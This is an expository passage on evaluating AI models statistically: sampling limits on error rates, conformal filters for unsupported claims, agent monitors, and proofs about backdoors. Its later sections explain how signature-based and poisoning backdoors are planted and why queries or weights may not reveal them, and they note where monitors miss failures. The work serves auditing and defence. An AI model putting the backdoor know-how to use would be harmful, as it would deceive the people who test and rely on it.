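False rejections don't invalidate the limit, since they only make the model look worse, and a person can review each one. It is harder to know which row applies, because a checker's false acceptance rate differs from model to model. The tester has to measure that rate on this model's errors, and a clean sample contains no known errors. The tester therefore has to find errors another way, such as by running a more thorough check on a larger sample.

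The calculation also depends on four conditions:

- The questions are a random sample of those that users will ask, including how users word them.
- The tester fixes the sample size in advance and doesn't stop at a convenient moment.
- The provider doesn't change the model after the test.
- The model answers test questions as it would answer the same questions in ordinary use.

Even when all four hold, sampling is a poor way to rule out rare errors. Setting an upper limit of 0.1% on the error rate takes about 3,000 cases with no errors, and a limit of one in a million takes about three million.

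### Asking the same question again

A model's right answer to a question doesn't guarantee a right answer the next time someone asks it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in families of four closely related questions. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related questions. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once on a family and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

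Much of the drop for the best models comes from requiring several right answers in a row. A model that is right 97% of the time, with unrelated errors, gets four in a row right only 89% of the time. But the drop also shows how errors are spread across families, which the single-try score can't. If a model always failed on the same few families and only on those, its consistent score would be about as high as its single-try score. The best models instead succeeded at least once on every family, so their errors were scattered among questions that they could sometimes answer. Most were errors of visual perception, which accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the benchmark, so the results are weaker evidence about text.

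Whether a model answers correctly also depends on how the question is worded. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested four models on the same questions in seven equivalent wordings, with five answers to each wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, pairs of answers to the same question more often had one correct and one wrong answer when the wordings differed than when they were the same. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, this happened in 6.6% of pairs with the same wording and 17.2% of pairs with different wordings. These are older models, but the result shows why 300 questions written by one tester aren't a random sample of what users will type.

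### How much the model's owner can help

Labelling hundreds of answers can be expensive, so an auditor may want the model's owner to do most of the work. In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) ask how much this can save an auditor who doesn't trust the owner.

Suppose the owner claims that the model answers 80% of questions correctly. The auditor draws fresh random questions, the owner reports whether the model got each one right, and the auditor rechecks a random few of these reports. Let *g* be the difference between the largest error in the claimed figure that the auditor will tolerate and the smallest error that the auditor must catch. The number of questions needed is proportional to 1/*g*², but the number of rechecks is proportional only to 1/*g*. Ignoring constant factors, a gap of two percentage points requires 2,500 questions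 and 50 rechecks.

Couteau and colleagues prove that no amount of help from the owner can reduce the number of fresh questions below this order, although help can reduce the amount of labelling the auditor has to do. The proof applies when the true rate is well away from 0% and 100%. Near 0%, fewer questions are enough, which is why 300 clean answers could establish a limit of 1%.

The auditor and the owner may also disagree about which answers are right. If they reach opposite verdicts on a share *ρ* of cases, the protocol has to work with a gap of *g* − 2*ρ*. Disagreement on 1% of cases then reduces the two-point gap to zero. The developers who reviewed software patches disagreed much more often than that.

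If both sides can generate test questions from a shared random seed, the number of questions also falls to the order of 1/*g*. The result then describes the model's accuracy on generated questions, which may differ from its accuracy on real ones.

### Removing doubtful claims at a chosen rate

An error rate for whole answers doesn't tell a user which parts of a long answer to distrust. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, describe a filter that removes doubtful claims and limits how often an unsupported one remains. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique for turning any score into a guarantee with the help of labelled cases. It works on a black box, in these steps:

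1. A model splits each answer into separate claims.
2. A program scores each claim, with higher scores for claims that seem more reliable. In one version, GPT-4 writes five more answers to the same question, and the score is the number of them that repeat the claim.
3. People label the claims in a set of earlier answers as supported or unsupported.
4. For each labelled answer, a program finds the lowest safe cut-off, above which every claim is supported.
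5. The program sorts these cut-offs and chooses one that is high enough for the desired share of answers.
6. In each new answer, it deletes the claims that don't score above the chosen cut-off and merges the rest.

For example, suppose an answer has four claims, scored 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, and only the one scored 0.7 is unsupported. The lowest safe cut-off is 0.7, which also removes the two supported claims below it. Now suppose nine labelled answers have lowest safe cut-offs of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.85. For an 80% guarantee, the program chooses the eighth, 0.7.

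A new answer also has a lowest safe cut-off, although nobody knows what it is. If the new answer comes from the same source as the nine, its cut-off is equally likely to fall in any of the ten places when all ten are sorted. In eight of those places it is no higher than the chosen 0.7, so every claim that survives is supported. With *n* labelled answers and a permitted error rate of *α*, the program takes the cut-off in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. A 99% guarantee therefore needs at least 99 labelled answers.

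The argument requires only that the cases be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the old and new cases is equally likely. Even random scores would give the same guarantee, but the filter would have to delete many more correct claims to meet it.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three sets. For biographies, removing about half of the claims raised the share of answers with no unsupported claim from about 25% to 80%. For questions from Google searches, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 percentage points. For mathematics problems, removing about a tenth of the steps raised it by a similar amount.

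The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of labelled answers. When the researchers repeatedly split their 50 cases into halves, one to set the cut-off and one to test it, the measured rate varied with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. Some of that variation came from the small test halves, but a user who labels only 25 answers could still end up with a filter whose rate is well below the target.

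### "Supported" claims and empty answers

In this method, a claim is "supported" if a chosen reference implies it. The reference could be a set of Wikipedia pages or everything a person can find through Google. If the reference is wrong, a false claim can count as supported, as with the out-of-date article on PayPal's website. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled the claims themselves using Google, and also counted subjective claims as supported. Labels can also come from an automated fact-checker, but the guarantee then covers agreement with the fact-checker, even where the fact-checker is wrong.

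An answer can also meet the guarantee without being useful. One problem was to compute *i*<sup>5</sup> + *i*<sup>−25</sup> + *i*<sup>45</sup>, where *i* is the square root of −1. GPT-4's output was 3*i*, but the correct answer is *i*. The filter removed the error and kept correct steps for two of the terms, so the user received true statements that didn't answer the question.

In the extreme case, the filter deletes every claim, and the empty answer counts as correct. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this in systems that give the model reference documents along with each question. At high targets, the filters kept few of the true claims and often left nothing useful. The paper proposes reporting how often an answer keeps at least one claim and whether it still contains enough information to answer the question. In its tests, small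 models trained to judge whether a text supports a claim scored claims at least as well as large language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

### When new cases differ from the labelled ones

Exchangeability fails when users start to ask different questions, and it can also fail when the model changes, even if the questions don't. Chen and colleagues set the cut-off with 50 labelled examples from GPT-4, then used it to filter the answers of smaller open-weight models. The share of fully supported answers could fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics problems.

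They also replaced some of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. The share of fully supported answers dropped sharply as the share of false claims grew. Adding enough false claims to the labelled cases brought the results back to the target, but left many more answers empty. To apply this fix, a user would also have to know roughly how many false claims to expect.

*Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) applies the same idea to reasoning, keeping the steps in a chain up to the point where an error becomes too likely. The researchers deliberately misused the method by setting the cut-off on arithmetic problems and applying it to the word problems in GSM8K. Of the openings kept, 14.8% contained an error, almost three times the 5% target. When they swapped the two sets of problems, the error rate stayed close to the target, but no theory guaranteed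 that it would.

Even the order of the questions can affect whether a method stays within its error limit. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) rearranged medical exam questions, for example by putting easy ones before hard ones. The permitted error rate was 20%, and the conformal factuality method exceeded it in all ten runs on the rearranged questions. The paper's own method, designed to keep errors within the limit at every point in a sequence, didn't exceed it in any run.

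### Why the average does not cover a given answer

Suppose a filter meets its 5% target, so 50 of 1,000 answers contain an unsupported claim. Nine of those 50 are among the 900 answers about well-known subjects, and the other 41 are among the 100 answers about obscure subjects. A user who asks about an obscure subject therefore faces a 41% chance of an unsupported claim, not 5%.

*Statistical methods for assessing the factual accuracy of large language models*, Bay Area Science's summary of later work on the method, makes the same criticism, that the filter may be more trustworthy on some topics than on others. If the system can recognise obscure subjects in advance, the developer can set a separate cut-off for them. Each group needs enough labelled answers, though, and can still mix harder and easier questions. Dividing the groups further eventually leaves one question in each and no labelled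 answers to learn from.

Zhang and colleagues point out that their protocol avoids such averages and needs no labelled cases, but it works only where someone can calculate how likely a check is to expose an error.

### Watching an agent while it works

An agent may take dozens of steps before it produces an answer, and stopping a failing run early saves money. But each additional check is another chance to stop a run that would have succeeded. If a monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each of ten steps, and the alarms are independent, it will stop about 40% of such runs.

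*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that controls false alarms over an agent's whole run. After each step, a verifier, such as a language model, scores the agent's progress. A program uses earlier runs with known outcomes to estimate how much more likely a sequence of scores is in failed runs than in successful ones. It updates this ratio after each step and raises an alarm when the ratio passes a threshold.

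To set the threshold, the program takes a separate set of labelled runs and records the highest ratio that each successful run reached. It then picks a value that few successful runs exceed, allowing for the sample size. The limit on false alarms holds no matter how many steps the agent takes, because the threshold is based on each run's highest ratio. If *α* is the permitted false alarm rate and *δ* is the permitted chance that the actual rate is higher, the method needs at least log *δ*/log(1 − *α*) successful runs. For *α* = 1% and *δ* = 5%, that is 299 runs, by the same arithmetic that gave the 1% limit for 300 clean answers.

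The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. On questions from HotpotQA, with a permitted false alarm rate of 40%, the method stopped 31% of successful runs and 78% of failing ones. If half of all runs failed, 24% of the runs it let through would be failures. Using the verifier's raw scores instead stopped 84% of failing runs, but also 60% of successful ones.

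Sadhuka and colleagues note that a user can limit missed failures instead by swapping the two kinds of run. According to Zhang and colleagues, a 2026 method by Cho and Sun also addresses missed failures, for systems that write and revise answers. It limits the chance that such a system releases an answer to a task it can't reliably solve. Both methods depend on labelled cases that resemble later use.

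### Backdoors that queries cannot find

Random sampling gives little evidence of how a model handles inputs chosen to make it fail. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a program that approves or refuses loans. The bank tests the program on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has added a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get a loan approved by slightly changing the application, such as the last digits of the requested amount.

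A crude backdoor would look for a fixed password in those digits. A stronger one uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that a program can check without the key. The backdoored program treats one part of the application as a message and another as a signature. If the signature is valid for the message, the program gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise, it behaves exactly like the original.

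Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no one without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the two programs differ, even by querying both freely. Any such input would contain a valid signature, so finding one would mean forging a signature. The proof assumes that the tester has only a realistic amount of computing power and that secure signature schemes exist, a standard assumption in cryptography. It applies to any classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories.

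The theorem is consistent with the sampling limit. The backdoored program's error rate on random applications is practically the same as the original's, and 300 clean cases still support the 1% limit for ordinary applicants. The limit doesn't apply to a customer who has bought a doctored application, because that application doesn't come from the source the bank sampled.

Catching such a customer helps the bank little, because even someone who has seen many doctored applications can't use them to make a new one. Blocking the applications the bank has caught therefore doesn't stop new ones. Further training may not remove the backdoor either, since Goldwasser and colleagues show that the signature version can survive it. Adding random noise to every application before the program processes it can disable a backdoor even if the bank hasn't found it, but the bank must know how large the attacker's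 changes can be, and too much noise worsens the program's ordinary decisions.

The theorem shows that such backdoors are possible, not that any company has planted one in a language model. Cruder backdoors can leave traces. In *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, Liu and Zou (2026) had text-classifying language models give a short reason for each verdict, then measured how much of the reason came from the text. When a hidden trigger changed the verdict, the reason often had little connection to the text. With 256 clean examples to set its threshold, this audit beat every other detector they tried against four common types of attack. It detected backdoors less well when the attacker also trained the model to give convincing reasons, and a more elaborate audit made up only part of the difference.

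### What access to the weights adds

Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous audits need more than black-box access. Anyone who reads the leap-year program's one line of code can see that it ignores century years, a mistake that random tests can easily miss. Language models are much harder to read, but an auditor can still use their weights to search for suspicious outputs, by calculating which small changes to an input push the output towards one instead of guessing. Defenders already use this kind of search to reconstruct triggers.

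*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that one common kind of backdoor can't have the protection of a digital signature. The attacker installs this kind only through the labels on the model's training examples, for instance by pairing every input that contains a trigger with a harmful response. For the attack to work, training must teach the model the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn from examples, the attacker can't install the backdoor this way either.

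Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules of the same form, each with a secret key. With an easy key, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. With a key that made learning the rule a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

The defender in this proof needs labelled examples of triggers, which the model's weights alone don't provide. An auditor who doesn't suspect a backdoor has no such examples. In one of Kaneko's experiments, an existing search method that uses the model's internals produced usable labels, but the defender needed more examples as the trigger rule became more complex.

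The proof also does not cover attackers who tamper with something other than the labels. Some of these attackers can plant backdoors that are undetectable even to people who have the weights. In one construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, the attacker uses the correct training program and data, and changes only the random numbers that training starts from. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) covers many more models, but only if the developer obfuscates each one before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand how.

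| Construction | What the examiner has | Models covered | What must be hard or possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Queries only | Any classifier | Forging a digital signature must be infeasible |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, altered random numbers | Weights and training data | Models built on random Fourier features, a simple older method | Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem related to lattices, must be hard |
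| Goldwasser and colleagues, altered random numbers | Weights and training data | Random networks with one hidden layer | Sparse PCA, a problem of finding hidden structure in noisy data, must be hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Weights and architecture | Neural networks released in obfuscated form | One-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation must exist |

None of the backdoor constructions that stay hidden from someone with the weights matches how companies release language models today. Kalavasis and colleagues extend theirs to language models by making a further assumption about hiding messages in ordinary text, and they call their constructions purely theoretical. Together, the results rule out a general guarantee that anyone with the weights can find every backdoor, but access to the weights may still help against the backdoors that attackers are likely to use.

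Evidence about how a developer trained the model could help where inspecting the finished model can't. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the developer could prove it ran an agreed training program correctly, with random numbers it didn't choose. This would prevent the attack on the random numbers, but it would require much more computation than ordinary training. It would also work only if the customer could specify the training program, which is difficult for a customer who is paying for the developer's expertise.

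Access to the weights also can't establish whether a claim about the world is true. The weights might show that a model is repeating an archive's catalogue rather than guessing, but they can't show whether the catalogue is still correct. A model that repeats an outdated total may be working as its developers intended.
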